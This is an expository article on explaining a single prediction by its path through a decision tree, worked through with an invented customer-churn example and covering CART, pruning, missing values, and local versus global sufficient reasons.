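# Explaining one customer's prediction by its path through a decision tree, and what the path guarantees

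## Decision trees and the explanation of a single prediction

A decision tree is a model that predicts an outcome by putting a case through a series of simple tests. Each test checks one recorded fact, and the result determines which test comes next. After the last test, the case reaches an end point, and the tree gives the prediction stored there. Suzuki (2026), in *Backward Compatibility in Tree-Based Explanations and Enhanced CART Algorithm*, names healthcare, finance and manufacturing as fields where such explainable models support risky decisions. A company that predicts which of its customers will leave can present one customer's path through the tests as the reason for that customer's prediction, though whether it is a good reason depends on what it is meant to explain.

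A feature is a recorded fact about a case, such as a customer's type of contract. An algorithm builds a decision tree from training cases, which are past cases with known outcomes. The root is the test at the top of the tree. Each possible answer to a test is a branch, which leads to another test or to a leaf. A leaf is an end point that holds a label (the predicted outcome) and the share of training cases reaching it that had each outcome. A case's decision path is the sequence of tests and answers that leads it from the root to its leaf.

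### The phone company's tree

An invented phone company has records of 1,000 past customers, 270 of whom left. Its decision tree has three tests. The first is whether the customer has a month-to-month contract. A customer without one is labeled "stays". For a customer with one, the second test is whether they have made at least 4 support calls. If they have, the label is "leaves". Otherwise, the third test is tenure, the time a customer has been with the company. Under 12 months gives "leaves", and 12 months or more gives "stays". A leaf is labeled "leaves" when more than half of the past customers who reached it left.

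| Past customers | Number | Left | Share who left | Gini impurity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 270 | 27% | 0.394 | not a leaf |
| Annual contract | 500 | 50 | 10% | 0.180 | stays |
| Month-to-month | 500 | 220 | 44% | 0.493 | not a leaf |
| Month-to-month, at least 4 calls | 100 | 80 | 80% | 0.320 | leaves |
| Month-to-month, under 4 calls | 400 | 140 | 35% | 0.455 | not a leaf |
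| Month-to-month, under 4 calls, tenure under 12 months | 150 | 90 | 60% | 0.480 | leaves |
| Month-to-month, under 4 calls, tenure 12 months or more | 250 | 50 | 20% | 0.320 | stays |

The share who left also serves as the leaf's score. The user guide of a popular software library, scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, defines a tree's probability for a class in just this way, as the fraction of the leaf's training cases that belong to the class. (The impurity column matters for how the algorithm chose the tests, which comes next.)

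Ana is a current customer with a month-to-month contract, 5 months' tenure and 1 support call. Her contract takes her to the test on calls, her single call takes her to the test on tenure, and her 5 months put her in the leaf where 90 of 150 past customers left, so her label is "leaves" and her score is 60%. Her path can be written as the sentence "The model predicts that Ana will leave because she has a month-to-month contract, has made fewer than 4 support calls and has been a customer for less than 12 months." Ben has the same contract and tenure but has made 6 calls, so his path ends after the test on calls, in a leaf with a score of 80%.

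Very little of this is about Ana. The 60% is the share of 150 other customers who left, and the remaining 60 customers stayed. Having few support calls, one of the three conditions, is also an odd reason to give for leaving, since month-to-month customers with few calls left much less often than those with many.

### How an algorithm chooses the tests

A learning algorithm, not anyone at the company, picked these tests from the records. The usual algorithm is still CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published as a book in 1984. scikit-learn uses an optimized version of it. In *Recursive Partitioning and Regression Trees*, Therneau and Atkinson (2026) say their rpart package for the statistical language R implements most of the 1984 book.

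CART starts with all 1,000 customers in one group. For each feature and each possible cut-off, it splits the group in two and measures how mixed the outcomes are in the two parts, commonly using Gini impurity. With two outcomes, and a share $p$ of customers who left, Gini impurity equals $2p(1-p)$, which is 0 when everyone in the group did the same thing and 0.5 when the group divides evenly. Therneau and Atkinson (2019), in *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning Using the RPART Routines*, interpret it as the chance of wrongly guessing a randomly drawn customer's outcome when the guess is made at random in the group's own proportions.

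The impurity of the whole group is 0.394. Splitting by contract produces two halves with impurities of 0.180 and 0.493, for an average of 0.336 weighted by size. If no other split gives a lower average, CART adopts the contract test and repeats the search independently within each half. Among the month-to-month customers, the test on calls lowers the impurity from 0.493 to a weighted average of 0.428, and among those with few calls, the test on tenure lowers it from 0.455 to 0.380.

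Choosing the test that removes the most wrong predictions can miss useful tests, such as the contract test. With no tests, the company would predict "stays" for everyone and be wrong about 270 people. The contract test splits the customers into two halves, but most people in each half stayed, so both would get the label "stays" and the company would still be wrong about 270 people. The test removes no errors, although it separates a group in which 10% left from one in which 44% did. Therneau and Atkinson use a similar case to argue for impurity, and add that when one outcome is much more common, the first few splits often cannot reduce the errors at all. Here the errors fall after further splits, and the finished tree is wrong about 180 of the 1,000 people.

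CART is greedy: it chooses the best available test at each point and never revises that choice. It works this way because finding the best possible tree is NP-complete under several definitions of "best", according to scikit-learn's documentation, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons that put greedy trees 1 to 2 percentage points behind optimal ones on average, and as much as 10 points behind on some datasets. Greedy trees can also change a good deal when the data change slightly. When Breiman (2001), who co-created CART, removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases.

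Left to run, CART keeps dividing until the groups are tiny, and by then many of the tests reflect accidents of the sample. So a second stage, pruning, cuts the tree back. It puts a price $\alpha$ on every leaf and looks for the version of the tree with the lowest total cost,

$$R_\alpha(T) = R(T) + \alpha\,|T|,$$

where $|T|$ is the number of leaves and $R(T)$ measures how badly the tree fits the training data. In scikit-learn, $R(T)$ is the impurity of the leaves, each counted by its share of the training cases. Every test then has a break-even price: the rise in $R$ that would follow from replacing the test, and everything below it, with a single leaf, divided by the number of leaves this would save. The test with the lowest break-even price is the weakest link and goes first.

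In the phone company's tree the weakest link is the test on tenure. Removing it would raise $R$ from 0.274 to 0.304 and save one leaf, so its break-even price is 0.030, against 0.031 for the test on calls and 0.040 for the test on contract. Set $\alpha$ a little above 0.030 and the tenure test disappears. Ana would then land in a leaf with all 400 month-to-month customers who made few calls, her score would be 35%, and her label would be "stays". (Under the traditional choice, where $R$ is the error rate, any price above 0.03 removes all three tests at once, and Ana's label is again "stays".)

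Analysts usually set $\alpha$ by cross-validation. They divide the data into, for example, ten parts, grow and prune trees on nine of them, check the predictions on the tenth, and repeat this until they have used each part once for checking. Therneau and Atkinson warn that the estimated error is often flat over a wide range of $\alpha$, where the choice of $\alpha$ is close to random. They recommend the simplest tree whose error lies within one standard error of the lowest. This is a sensible convention, but the label given to a customer near the middle of the range, like Ana, can depend on it.

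### Why trees have a name for being interpretable

In the most famous statement of the case, Breiman wrote that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+," and gave them a B for prediction. He supported the B by comparing single CART trees with random forests, which take a vote among many trees grown with some randomness. On a letter-recognition task, the single tree was wrong 12.4% of the time and the forest 3.4%. On a diabetes dataset, the two were nearly level, at 25.3% and 24.2%. He gave forests an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow a vote among a hundred trees.

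Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, objects that the B applies to CART, not to decision trees in general, because a greedy search may miss a better tree. Modern methods find accurate trees with few leaves in seconds or minutes. The objection seems right, within limits. If the 1 to 2 points from the later comparisons carried over to Breiman's datasets, they would close the gap on diabetes but leave most of it on letters. Rudin's claim, though, is mainly about noisy problems like diabetes, where people with the same recorded facts can have different outcomes.

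Breiman supported the A+ only with a story. In the late 1970s he worked on a study of delays in criminal cases and showed a large tree to a gathering of Colorado judges. One of its tests separated out District N, where cases took longer. He didn't comment on it, but on the way out he heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge could certainly read the tree, but he may not have understood what it showed.

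In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offers something closer to a criterion, which he calls simulatability. A model is transparent in this sense if a person can use the input and the model to work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Ana's prediction easily meets this criterion because it takes three comparisons and no arithmetic. But Lipton did not conclude that trees are inherently interpretable. No one can work through a deep enough tree in reasonable time, and he thought such a tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers who rely on the criterion therefore tend to limit the depth of their trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, caps the depth of its standard trees to keep them simulatable.

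In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) criticize a simpler idea. People expect explanations from trees to be short because the explanation is the path, and a path usually involves only a few of the available features. They object that paths often contain conditions the prediction does not need.

All of these arguments conflate two kinds of explanation. A local explanation gives the reason for the model's prediction in one case, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves over all possible cases. Ana's path is a local explanation, while the whole tree that the judges in Colorado looked at is a global one.

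### What a path can be faithful to

An explanation can be short and readable and still be wrong. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it correctly describes what it claims to explain. Most researchers specify in advance what is being explained. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it accurately reflects what the model does with the single input in question.

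Shanklin and colleagues find that even when it is settled what an explanation should accurately reflect, standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures they examine apply to explanations that pick out certain words in a text. The first is whether the model's score holds up when only those words are kept, and the second is whether the score falls when they are deleted. If a text has two phrases, either of which is enough for the prediction, an explanation that names just one does well on the first measure and badly on the second, because the other phrase is still there after the deletion. They conclude that "accurately reflects" leaves choices open, and that people have to justify those choices by how they intend to use the explanation. A path through a tree requires an earlier choice about what it should reflect, since there are at least four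 possibilities.

One is the tree's computation, which is the sequence of tests the program ran for Ana, with their results. A correctly marked path records exactly that, so on this reading it is faithful almost by definition.

Another is the function the tree computes. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) defines this function as a mapping from each possible combination of feature values to a label, regardless of the steps in between. Ana's path correctly describes part of the function, because anyone who meets its three conditions gets the label "leaves". But trees with different tests can compute the same function, so some conditions on a path may reflect the particular tree and not the function.

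The word "because" can also refer to the customer's real situation, meaning whatever is going on in Ana's life that might make her leave. Most people take it this way, and the judge took the test on District N this way too. The tree contained only the fact that cases there took longer, not why, and slow judges were one of several possible reasons. Similarly, the phone company's records show that new month-to-month customers with few support calls often left, but they could have left for many different reasons.

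Finally, the object may be another model. A company might make its predictions with a neural network and train a tree to imitate it, so that it has something readable to show. Such a tree is called a surrogate tree, and a path through it explains the network's prediction only to the extent that the tree matches the network. Even a close imitation may predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a simple linear model to imitate a neural network that predicted medical insurance costs. The imitation accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but only 67% of the variation in the actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the costs accounted for 78%.

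## How a path is traced and what it guarantees

A program traces a customer's path while making the prediction in the usual way. Starting at the root, it compares the customer's value for the tested feature with the cut-off, records the result as a condition and follows the matching branch. It repeats this at each test until it reaches a leaf, then returns the label, the score and the list of conditions.

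The stored tests differ slightly from those in a plain description of the tree. Each scikit-learn test checks whether a value is at most some threshold, which the standard method sets halfway between two neighboring values in the training cases. If the phone company counts calls and months in whole numbers, the threshold is 3.5 for calls and 11.5 for tenure, provided that some past customers had the values just on either side. A yes-or-no fact, such as having a month-to-month contract, becomes a column of ones and zeros with a threshold of 0.5. Ana's trace then runs as follows.

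| Step | Test | Ana's value | Answer | Condition recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month-to-month at most 0.5? | 1 | no | month-to-month > 0.5 |
| 2 | Calls at most 3.5? | 1 | yes | calls ≤ 3.5 |
| 3 | Tenure at most 11.5? | 5 | yes | tenure ≤ 11.5 |
| 4 | None (leaf) | | | "leaves", 60% |

Ben's path stops at the second test, so the program never looks at his tenure.

### From a list of conditions to a box

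The phone company's tree tests each feature once, but larger trees often test the same feature more than once on a path. A small tree in scikit-learn's guide, which sorts iris flowers into species, tests whether the petal is at most 0.80 cm wide and, if not, whether it is at most 1.75 cm wide. The path for a flower with a petal 1.3 cm wide therefore has two conditions, which merge into one requiring a width above 0.80 cm and up to 1.75 cm.

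An algorithm that Suzuki sets out does this merging along the way. It keeps a lower bound $l_j$ and an upper bound $u_j$ for every feature $j$, starting at minus and plus infinity. When a case passes the test $x_j \le v$, the algorithm sets $u_j$ to $v$. When the case fails it, the algorithm sets $l_j$ to $v$. At the leaf, the whole path has become

$$l_j < x_j \le u_j \quad \text{for every feature } j.$$

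If each feature is an axis, these bounds enclose a box. Ana's box contains everyone with a month-to-month contract, at most 3.5 calls and at most 11.5 months' tenure. A feature that the path does not test keeps its infinite bounds and does not appear in the explanation.

The algorithm replaces an old bound without checking that the new one is tighter. This is safe in a tree grown by CART, which chooses each threshold from the values of the training cases that reached that test, because those values already lie inside the current bounds. In a tree edited by hand, "at most 12" might come after "at most 6", and the replacement would make the box too large. The definition that Izza and colleagues use avoids this problem by taking, for each feature, the values that all the tests on the path allow. This also works for unordered categories.

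These steps take little computation. The number of comparisons is at most the depth of the tree, $d$. Suzuki gives a running time of $O(m+d)$ for the prediction and the box together, where $m$ is the number of features, because the program must set up two bounds even for features it never tests. Depth usually grows slowly with the number of training cases. In a balanced tree that gives every training case its own leaf, a path has about 10 tests for 1,000 customers and about 20 for a million.

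Merging loses the order of the tests. Ana's box would be the same if the tree had tested tenure first, so the box correctly describes which customers share her leaf but no longer records the sequence of tests the program ran. Losing the order is an advantage for some purposes. Suzuki wants to know how much a customer's explanation changes when a company retrains its tree on new data, and boxes make it easy to count the features that entered or left the explanation, or to measure how far the bounds moved.

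A path gives a box only if each test uses a single feature. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) also allows tests that add features together. In its example, a tree uses the room temperature, $T_1$, and the warmth added by a heater, $T_2$, to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. For a room at −10 °C and a heater adding 20 °C, the path amounts to $0 < T_1 + T_2 < 100$, a slanted strip in which neither temperature has limits of its own until the other is fixed. When $T_1$ is −10, for instance, the water is liquid for any $T_2$ between 10 and 110.

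### How software shows the path

In scikit-learn, the `decision_path` method returns a matrix with a row for each customer and a column for each test or leaf, marking the ones the customer passed through. The `apply` method returns the leaf each customer reached. The user must then look up the feature and threshold at each test. scikit-learn's *Understanding the decision tree structure* provides a short script for this. For the first flower in its example, the script prints that 2.4 is greater than 0.800000011920929 and that 5.1 is greater than 4.950000047683716. The extra digits appear because scikit-learn converts all features to 32-bit numbers, which cannot hold most decimal fractions exactly.

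In R, a function in rpart lists the tests that lead to any chosen node in the tree, but the user must first find the customer's leaf. A companion package, rpart.plot, is more convenient because it can add a column with each customer's rule to a table of predictions, and it merges repeated tests. Togaware's *Rules Using Rpart Plot*, a tutorial on predicting rain, shows one leaf with a 36% chance of rain tomorrow when the humidity at 3 p.m. is 72 to 83 and the wind gusts are below 42. When rpart.plot attaches such a rule to an individual prediction, it joins the two with "because" by default. Ana's row would read roughly "0.60 because contract is monthly & calls < 4 & tenure < 12", which a manager could easily take as a statement about Ana rather than about the tree.

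Other tools, such as the Python library dtreeviz by Parr, Lapusan and Grover, draw the path. dtreeviz has a function that explains the path of a single case, and Parr and Grover describe a view that shows only the route from the root to the leaf. The library also works with XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up the outputs of many trees. In a TensorFlow tutorial, the user traces one case through a tree from a forest in the same way. A path through one tree explains that tree's output, not the combined prediction. dtreeviz can now also have a language model write an explanation to accompany the drawing. That text needs checking against the path, because the language model can introduce errors that tracing cannot.

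### Missing values

Tracing a path is simple when the program has a value for every test. Suppose the phone company has lost the record of Ana's tenure. The program can still apply the tests on contract and calls, but at the third test it has no tenure to compare with 11.5. Programs handle missing values in several ways, and the method used can determine her label.

scikit-learn prepares for gaps during training. For each possible threshold, it tries sending all the cases with a missing value one way and then the other, and keeps the direction that separates the outcomes better. Later cases with a gap go the same way. *Trinary Decision Trees for handling missing data* (2023) attributes a very similar method to Twala and colleagues (2008). If no training case lacked the feature, scikit-learn has learned no direction and sends the new case to whichever branch received more training cases. For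 Ana that is the branch for 12 months or more, with 250 past customers against 150. Her label changes to "stays" because the company lost a number.

rpart instead looks for a stand-in. During training it finds back-up tests on other features that divide the customers in nearly the same way as the main test. (It calls them surrogate splits, but they have nothing to do with surrogate trees.) A back-up for tenure might be the number of bills the company has sent. By default rpart keeps up to five for each test and tries them in order, and if the customer lacks all of those features too, it follows the majority. Users can also tell it to stop there and predict from the group the customer has reached.

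C4.5, a tree-building algorithm that Quinlan published in 1993, sends the case down both branches and weights each by its share of the training cases. Ana's score would be

$$\tfrac{150}{400}\times 60\% + \tfrac{250}{400}\times 20\% = 35\%.$$

| Handling of Ana's missing tenure | Where she ends up | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-up test that indicates a short tenure | leaf for under 12 months | 60% | leaves |
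| Larger branch | leaf for 12 months or more | 20% | stays |
| Stop at the test | group of 400 with few calls | 35% | stays |
| Both branches, weighted | both leaves | 35% | stays |

None of these methods is obviously wrong for prediction, but each needs a different explanation. With a back-up test, the explanation should state the condition actually tested, "has received fewer than 12 bills", but rpart's list of the tests leading to a leaf does not show when a customer got there through a back-up. If Ana is sent down the larger branch, an ordinary path display would list "tenure of 12 months or more", which is false of her. The condition should read "12 months or more, or unknown". C4.5 has no single path to show.

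scikit-learn's own example script can even print the wrong direction. It does not check which branch the case took but compares the value with the threshold again. In Python any such comparison with a missing number comes out false, so the script prints "greater than" whichever way the case went. A safer script would look at which test or leaf the case visited next.

A scikit-learn contributor objected on the project's discussion page that always choosing the larger branch biases predictions, and proposed choosing a branch at random, with probability proportional to its size. This would remove the bias on average, but Ana's path could then change between runs. Her record would go to the short-tenure leaf 37.5% of the time, so it could get "leaves" in one run and "stays" in the next.

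### Categories, scales and cut-offs

A correct path can also contain terms that nobody at the company uses. scikit-learn 1.8 accepts only numbers, so analysts usually replace a feature like payment method with a yes-or-no column for each method, called one-hot encoding. The path might then contain "card ≤ 0.5" and "bank transfer ≤ 0.5", which together mean the customer pays in some other way. Merging intervals does not help because the program treats the columns as unrelated features, so someone has to translate the conditions back. scikit-learn's developers added direct support for categories to the development version in July 2026.

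New categories cause more trouble. Suppose the phone company introduces a weekly contract after building the tree. If the tree uses a yes-or-no column for month-to-month contracts, weekly customers get a "no" and land in the leaf with a score of 10%, although every past customer in that leaf had an annual contract. rpart, which handles categories directly, leaves a customer with an unfamiliar category at the last node they can reach. Here that is the root, so the score is 27% and the path is empty. The empty path is arguably the better explanation because it shows that the tree has no basis for a more specific prediction.

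Trees do not need features on a common scale, but companies often rescale the data anyway, using a step built for another model. If the average tenure were 24 months with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold of 11.5 months would appear in the path as −0.625, which is easy to convert back. Recovering readable conditions is much harder after principal component analysis, which replaces the original features with weighted mixtures of them, because a condition on a mixture does not translate into separate conditions on calls and tenure. scikit-learn's guide lists ease of interpretation as an advantage of trees, but it also suggests considering this analysis before training one. A company that plans to show customers their paths is probably better off without principal component analysis.

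Values close to a threshold also need care because the displayed threshold may differ from the stored one. When all the training values of a feature are whole numbers, rpart.plot by default rounds its thresholds to whole numbers, so 11.5 appears as 12. This makes no difference while the company counts tenure in whole months. If it later records fractions, a month-to-month customer with 1 call and a tenure of 11.7 months will meet every condition on Ana's displayed path, but the program will predict "stays" because 11.7 is more than 11.5. The manual advises turning off the rounding if fractions are possible.

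Exact ties and very large numbers can cause similar trouble. In scikit-learn, a value equal to the threshold goes with the smaller values, while in rpart's printed trees it goes with the larger ones, so copying thresholds from one program to the other can send a few customers down a different branch. The 32-bit format holds only about seven significant digits, so a sign-up time stored as seconds since 1970, now around 1.8 billion, would be off by up to about a minute.

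Even with exact numbers, the path does not show how close a customer is to the edge of the box. A customer with 11 months' tenure whose record otherwise matches Ana's follows the same path, but a month later that customer's score will drop from 60% to 20%. Printing the customer's own value next to each condition, as scikit-learn's script does, lets the reader see how close the value is to the threshold.

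### The guarantee

Once the recorded conditions match the stored tests, a path comes with a firm guarantee: every case that satisfies all its conditions ends in the same leaf. If $B$ is Ana's box, then for every possible customer $x$,

$$x \in B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{leaf}(x) = \text{leaf}(\text{Ana}).$$

Izza and colleagues state this guarantee for the label. It also covers the score, because a leaf stores both.

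Any customer who meets Ana's three conditions reaches the same leaf as Ana, which can be proved by following both customers down the tree. Both start at the root and have month-to-month contracts, so both go on to the test on calls. Both have at most 3.5 calls, so they go on to the test on tenure, and both have at most 11.5 months, so they reach the same leaf. The argument works for a path of any length, because two cases with the same answer at the same test must go to the same place next.

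The guarantee depends on every case fitting exactly one path, which Izza and colleagues make an explicit assumption. Each test in an ordinary tree has answers that cover all the possibilities and never overlap. Any two paths therefore separate at some test, where one requires a value up to the threshold and the other a value above it, so no customer can satisfy both. Izza and colleagues point to a well-known published tree in which some cases fit no path, and to recent learning tools that produce paths with contradictory conditions, which no case can follow. These defects leave some cases without a prediction or add useless branches, but the guarantee still holds for a path that a real case has followed. Missing values can break the guarantee, so the condition must include "or unknown" wherever the program uses that rule.

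The guarantee covers combinations of values that no past customer had, and it holds whatever the customer's age, address or phone model, because the path does not test them. It is also broader than a guarantee based on Ana's exact values. A sufficient reason is a set of a case's own feature values that fixes the label whatever the other features are (Izza and colleagues call it a weak abductive explanation). Ana's contract, 1 call and 5 months of tenure are a sufficient reason, but it applies only to customers with exactly those three values. Her path applies to anyone on a month-to-month contract with 0 to 3 calls and 0 to 11 months of tenure, which covers 48 combinations of calls and tenure.

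Methods that explain a model by sampling its predictions cannot provide this guarantee. The best known, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), makes many altered copies of a customer's record, runs the model on each one, and fits a simple formula to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The formula's weights indicate which features seem to matter near that customer, but they do not define a region where the label is certain to stay the same. Even a sampling method that does return a rule can only estimate how often the rule holds. If one in every 1,000 customers who fit a rule is an exception, a random sample of 1,000 of them will wrongly suggest that the rule has no exceptions about 37% of the time.

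LIME does have the advantage of needing only the model's predictions, so it works on models that have no path to read. State and colleagues discuss an approach between LIME and tracing a path, a surrogate tree that imitates the model only near one case. A path through this tree has the full guarantee for the surrogate's predictions, but not for the model's.

Every customer in Ana's leaf must meet all three of her conditions, but a customer can get the same label without meeting them all. Ben, for example, made 6 calls and also gets "leaves". The path therefore does not show that the tree needed every condition to predict the label. Ana's contract and short tenure would have been enough, whatever her call count. A path can also leave out other conditions that would guarantee the label. Ben's path does not test tenure, but his contract and his 5 months would also have guaranteed his label.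 Reversing a condition may not change the prediction. If Ana made three more calls, she would move to Ben's leaf and still get "leaves". The guarantee applies only to what the tree will predict, not to what a customer will do.

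## One path compared with the whole tree

Ana's path is one of four in the phone company's tree. A path is a single conjunction, which means that all its conditions must hold at once, and the tree is the set of all its paths. Two of the four end in "leaves", and together they reduce to one line:

$$\text{leaves} \iff \text{month-to-month} \;\wedge\; (\text{calls} \ge 4 \;\vee\; \text{tenure} < 12).$$

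This line is a global explanation of the tree's labels, though not of its scores. Readers can see from it, but not from Ana's path, that a month-to-month contract is necessary for "leaves" and that, with such a contract, either many calls or a short tenure is enough.

According to *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), a local explanation should cover both the prediction and the effect of small changes to the case. By this standard, a path is only half of a local explanation. Ana's path explains her label, but finding out how a longer tenure would affect the prediction requires looking at the path next to hers.

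### What a reader cannot learn from Ana's path

The tree labels annual customers "stays" after a single test, no matter how many support calls they have made. Half of the past customers had annual contracts, so calls made no difference to the tree's prediction for them. A manager who sees only Ana's path might wrongly assume that the tree takes every customer's calls into account.

Readers can just as easily misread what a path leaves out. Ana's path has no test for gender, but it would look the same if the tree tested the gender of annual customers. The company could show every month-to-month customer their path without revealing that test. Someone has to inspect the whole tree to establish that it never uses gender.

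The most common summary of a whole tree ranks its features by importance. scikit-learn's built-in method computes a feature's importance by adding up the impurity that its tests remove, weighting each test by the share of training cases that reach it. It then scales the importances to add up to 100%.

| Feature | Impurity removed at its test | Share of customers reaching the test | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
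| Contract | 0.058 | 100% | 48% |
| Support calls | 0.065 | 50% | 27% |
| Tenure | 0.075 | 40% | 25% |

The ranking describes the tree fairly well but explains Ana's prediction badly. It puts calls above tenure, but no number of calls would change Ana's label, while a tenure of 12 months or more would. Tenure comes last only because few customers reach its test, and Ana is one of those few. The ranking also doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect, such as whether a long tenure counts for or against leaving. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) makes the same complaint about importance scores in general, that they identify the features that matter but not how the model uses them.

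### One customer selects the path, but the rule is general

Ana's record determines which path the company shows her, but the path's conditions don't refer to her, so the path covers every customer who meets them. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) calls a rule like hers path-based, to distinguish it from an instance-based rule for one customer's exact values. Izza and colleagues call explanations built from a path's conditions instance-independent.

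A path is more general when more customers reach its leaf. The path for annual customers has one condition and covered 500 of the 1,000 past customers, so the "local" explanation given to any one of them applies equally to the other 499. In a deep tree, a path with a dozen conditions might cover five people.

### A large tree can have short paths

Lipton's criterion of simulatability can apply to the whole model or to one prediction. He noticed that a tree can meet it for one prediction but not as a whole, because the number of nodes can grow much faster than the distance from the root to a leaf. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves is too large for a person to take in, but each of its paths has only ten tests.

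Path length depends heavily on how balanced the tree is. In the most lopsided tree with 1,024 leaves, where every test splits off a single leaf, the longest path has 1,023 tests. The average may still be low if most customers reach a leaf after a few tests. *Beyond Sparsity* (2017) therefore measures a tree by its average path length, the average number of tests a case goes through. In the phone company's tree, 500 past customers went through one test, 100 through two and 400 through three, for an average of 1.9, and Ana's path is longer than most of theirs.

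In *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* (2026), Souza and colleagues define the size of an explanation as the number of distinct features on the path, rather than the number of tests. By this measure, the iris path from earlier has a size of one, because both of its tests use petal width.

A decision list is also readable but lacks this advantage. It is a series of rules tried in order, and the first rule that fits gives the label. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) counts the earlier rules as part of the explanation of a decision, because the customer needs to know why none of them applied. The explanation for a customer who matches the fortieth rule is therefore very long, since it must also cover the 39 rules before it.

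Even a single path can be too long to be useful. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) reports that this often happens in trees learned from modern datasets, because the trees are so large. It proposes building several small trees and running them in sequence. The program stops at the first tree that gives a positive label and shows only the path through that tree. This shortened the explanations of positive predictions by more than 40%. The path leaves out the tests run in earlier trees, so it is not faithful to the whole computation. It is still a valid rule, because anyone who meets its conditions gets a positive label from either an earlier tree or this one. Negative predictions don't benefit, since every tree in the sequence has to give a negative label.

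### Features that are enough for one customer, or for everyone

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, made the contrast between local and global precise enough to prove theorems about it. Their local sufficient reason is the sufficient reason defined earlier, written for a model $f$, a customer $x$, a set of features $S$ and any values $z$ of the other features:

$$f(x_S;\, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

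$S$ is a global sufficient reason if the same holds for every possible customer $x$.

Contract and tenure are enough to determine Ana's predicted label. For Ben, contract and calls are enough, and so are contract and tenure. To cover all customers, the company needs all three features, because no pair determines the label for everyone. Contract and calls do not determine Ana's label, and neither do calls and tenure. Contract and tenure do not determine the label of a month-to-month customer who has been with the company for years.

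Bassan and colleagues prove that every model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, meaning one from which no feature can be dropped. Suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both global sufficient reasons, and customers $x$ and $z$ agree on the features that the two sets share. Then there is a possible third customer with $x$'s values on $S_1$ and $z$'s values on $S_2$. This customer must get the same label as $x$, because $S_1$ is sufficient, and the same label as $z$, because $S_2$ is sufficient. So $x$ and $z$ have the same label, which means the shared features are sufficient by themselves. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ were different minimal sets, their shared features would form a smaller sufficient set, which contradicts their being minimal.

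This argument fails for a single customer. Ben's two sets share only the contract, which does not fix his label. Let $x$ be Ben, with 6 calls and 5 months, and let $z$ be a month-to-month customer with 1 call and 24 months. The third customer has 6 calls and 24 months and gets "leaves", like Ben, but $z$ gets "stays". The proof does not carry over because contract and tenure are enough to fix the label at 5 months but not at 24.

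One case can have a very large number of minimal sets. Bassan and colleagues give the example of a model that labels a case positive when at least half of its yes-or-no features are "yes". If a case has 20 features and all are "yes", any ten of them are enough to guarantee the label but nine are not, so the case has 184,756 minimal sets.

Having only one minimal set makes the global search easy. A program starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn, leaving it out if the remaining features still determine the label. The resulting set is minimal, and because there is only one minimal set, it is also the smallest. To check a set, the program compares pairs of leaves with different labels. The set fails if the paths to any such pair do not contradict each other on any feature in the set. For example, the set containing contract and calls fails because the two leaves below the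 tenure test both require a month-to-month contract and fewer than 4 calls but have different labels. Even a tree with 1,000 leaves has only 499,500 pairs of leaves.

For a single customer, the same search can miss the smallest set. Suppose an annual customer with 1 call and 24 months' tenure has the label "stays". If the program tries to drop the contract first, it succeeds, because customers with few calls and a long tenure are labelled "stays" on either contract. It can then drop neither calls nor tenure, so it ends with a set of two. If it had tried the contract last, it would have ended with the contract alone. Both sets are minimal, but only the second is the smallest, and the program can't determine in advance which order will produce it. With 30 features, there are more than a billion possible sets.

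Barceló and colleagues (2020) showed that deciding whether a customer has a sufficient reason of at most a given size is NP-complete for trees. Bassan and colleagues cite this result and show that the global version takes only polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the tree's size. The global version isn't easier for every kind of model. For linear models, which add up weighted features, the smallest set for one customer is easy to find, while the smallest global set is hard to find.

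I would not let the NP-completeness worry a company with a small tree, where a computer can try every set at once.

A search limited to short reasons is also manageable in larger trees. With 30 features, there are only 4,525 sets of one, two or three features to check.

The global set is easy to find but often uninformative. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) point out in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it may include nearly every feature, as it does in the phone company's tree. It is most useful for ruling features out, because a feature outside the set cannot change anyone's label. The company could use it to show that gender plays no direct part in its labels, which no single path can establish.

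The paper also studies a looser requirement. If one customer is drawn at random and a second is drawn from those with the same values for the features in $S$, the two must get the same label with at least a target probability. Among the phone company's past customers, contract alone reaches 75%, because two annual customers always get the same label and two month-to-month customers do half the time. When the target is below 100%, there can be many minimal global sets. Finding one for a tree is still easy under common assumptions, such as independent features. For a single customer, even finding a minimal set becomes hard, let alone the smallest.

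"Global" has another meaning in some of this research. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, define a global abductive explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees a given label for everyone who has them. For example, "annual contract" is such an explanation for "stays". If the features are all yes-or-no, every path is also such an explanation, so the path that explains one customer's label is global in this sense. Ordyniak and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can find the smallest such rule, even for a single tree, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. Global explanations of trees are therefore easy to compute if they are lists of features, but the smallest rules probably are not.

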